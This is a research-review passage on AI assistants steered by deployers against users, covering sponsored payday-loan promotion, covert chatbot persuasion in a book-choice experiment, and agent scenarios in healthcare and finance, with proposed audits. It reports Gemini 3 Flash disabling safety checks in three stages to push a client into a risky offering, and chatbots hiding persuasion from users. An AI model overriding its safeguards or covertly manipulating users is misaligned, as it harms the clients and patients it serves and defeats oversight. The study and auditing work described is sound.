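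Maier and colleagues found even higher rates of promotion, in 96% of trials across the ten open models and in all 200 trials with the two OpenAI models. They counted a reply as a promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against payday loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimate that such cases make up less than 2% of the total. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because even if none of them were miscounted, the error rate could be as high as about 10%. The true rates may be somewhat lower than reported but are probably still high.

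Asking for a comparison is unlikely to help here. Maier and colleagues point out that a person who needs cash by Friday is in a poor position to shop around. They see safety training by the model's maker as the only remaining control, but a deployer could also refuse the sponsorship, and a regulator could forbid it.

### Tests with patients and investors

Travel and shopping tests are a rough guide to how models behave in hospitals and brokerages, where the stakes are higher and developers train models to be more careful. Few experiments have a model represent a hospital's or broker's interests while it serves a patient or client. The closest is *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), which places AI agents in simulated workplaces where they can use tools and take several steps on their own.

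In one scenario, an agent handled treatment for a patient with very early signs of knee arthritis while the facility pressed it to meet a quota for service use. GPT-5.1 checked the guidelines, noted the pressure and chose six weeks of physical therapy. The model's overall rate of misbehaviour in the healthcare scenarios was 15.2%, which the study describes as low. A hospital handling 1,000 such cases a month might not consider that low, since it would mean about 152 instances of misbehaviour a month.

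In a financial case, a client wanted $450,000 invested cautiously. The agent had hidden instructions to put money into a risky share offering, because the sponsor faced a $200 million penalty if subscriptions fell below a minimum. In three stages, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the safety checks that blocked it from doing so. This is much worse than recommending an expensive flight, but it is a single transcript, chosen to illustrate a kind of failure. The pressure was also far more extreme than in any of the SEC's cases against robo-advisers. The two cases show that some models can put a deployer's goal ahead of a client's in these settings, but they don't show how often this would happen with an ordinary bank's instructions.

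Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied a different conflict that also arises in nursing homes, where the person typing is often a relative but the patient lives with the result. They kept the medical facts the same and had the user express a preference for worse care. In matched cases about older adults, the preference had a similar effect whether it came from the patient or a caregiver, and the models seldom checked what the patient wanted.

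No deployer gains anything in that study. But if a model gives much weight to whoever is instructing it and little to who bears the consequences, a patient has little protection when an insurer's assistant discusses her with her son or with the insurer's staff.

### Whether people notice

Biased advice does no harm if people notice the bias and discount it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

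Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had promoted. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. The detection score is the average of these scores.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
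| Chatbot that listed them first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion that the chatbot tried to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

By chance alone, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book. Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion redirected the equivalent of half the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly. When the chatbot tried to hide its persuasion, it became less effective but harder to detect, which a company worried about complaints might accept.

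The label and warning lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the experiment's size, the true effect could range from zero to a reduction of about 12 points. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book. This result for a software adviser fits the older finding that people discount a human adviser's advice too little when the adviser discloses a conflict of interest.

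Salvi and colleagues did not show that anyone was worse off. They picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, so most people who had wanted their book still did.

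People may well be more careful with their savings than with a free book. They may also find financial advice harder to judge, because a description can tell them whether a novel appeals to them but not what a fund will return. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

### What companies promise about advertising

Salvi and colleagues note that AI companies once called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort." According to Maier and colleagues, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks the ads were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

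*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares what the companies' official documents say about advertising in their assistants:

- OpenAI may show advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to eligible users of its Free and Go plans.
- Google shows them above and below its AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them.
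- Microsoft delivers them in parts of Copilot.
- Meta's assistant helps people find products, but Meta's documents don't disclose any paid placement or ranking by advertisers in its answers.

The usual approach is to label advertisements clearly and keep them visually apart from the answer. If the companies do this, the most relevant result from the book experiment is probably the small effect of placement rather than the 61% for persuasion. The main risk is that advertising could influence the answer itself, which OpenAI has promised to prevent in ChatGPT.

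These descriptions come from the companies, and a user can't verify them by reading one answer. Ordinary quality tests might miss the problem too. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to embed ads in their replies lowered their scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks. An outside auditor could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts that receive ads and from accounts on the same plan that don't. If advertisers' products appeared more often in answers to the accounts with ads, the company's promise would be in doubt.

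### What real deployers write

Experiments like these are a good way to establish cause and effect. In the book experiment, participants were randomly assigned to the persuasive chatbot, so the chatbot's instructions explain the difference between the groups. The effect of adding a request for a table is equally clear, because nothing else in the customer's message changed. The 47% for sponsored flights is a less clear measure of sponsorship's effect, because a model might sometimes suggest an expensive flight to a wealthy customer without any sponsor. Researchers can measure how often that happens by running the same test without the sponsorship request.

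The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so their results show what would happen if an insurer told its assistant to avoid the subject of appeals, not whether any insurer has done so. Users can't easily find out, because OpenAI tells its models to keep a deployer's instructions private by default and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. A bank's chatbot may therefore decline to say whether it has instructions to promote certain funds.

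A regulator or court that obtained an insurer's system prompt could test how the prompt changes the assistant's answers. Suppose it asked the assistant 200 questions about denied care, then asked the same model the same questions with a neutral prompt. If the neutral version mentioned the right to appeal in 180 replies and the insurer's version in 60, the insurer's prompt would be the likely cause of the difference. The test would be quick and cheap and would need no patient records.

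Reviewing the system prompt would miss a bias that the deployer had trained into the model. Wu and colleagues used only written instructions and left other methods to later research. A broker, for example, could train a model on past conversations and reward the ones that led to profitable sales. The system prompt might then be neutral. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to compare the broker's model with the version from before that training.
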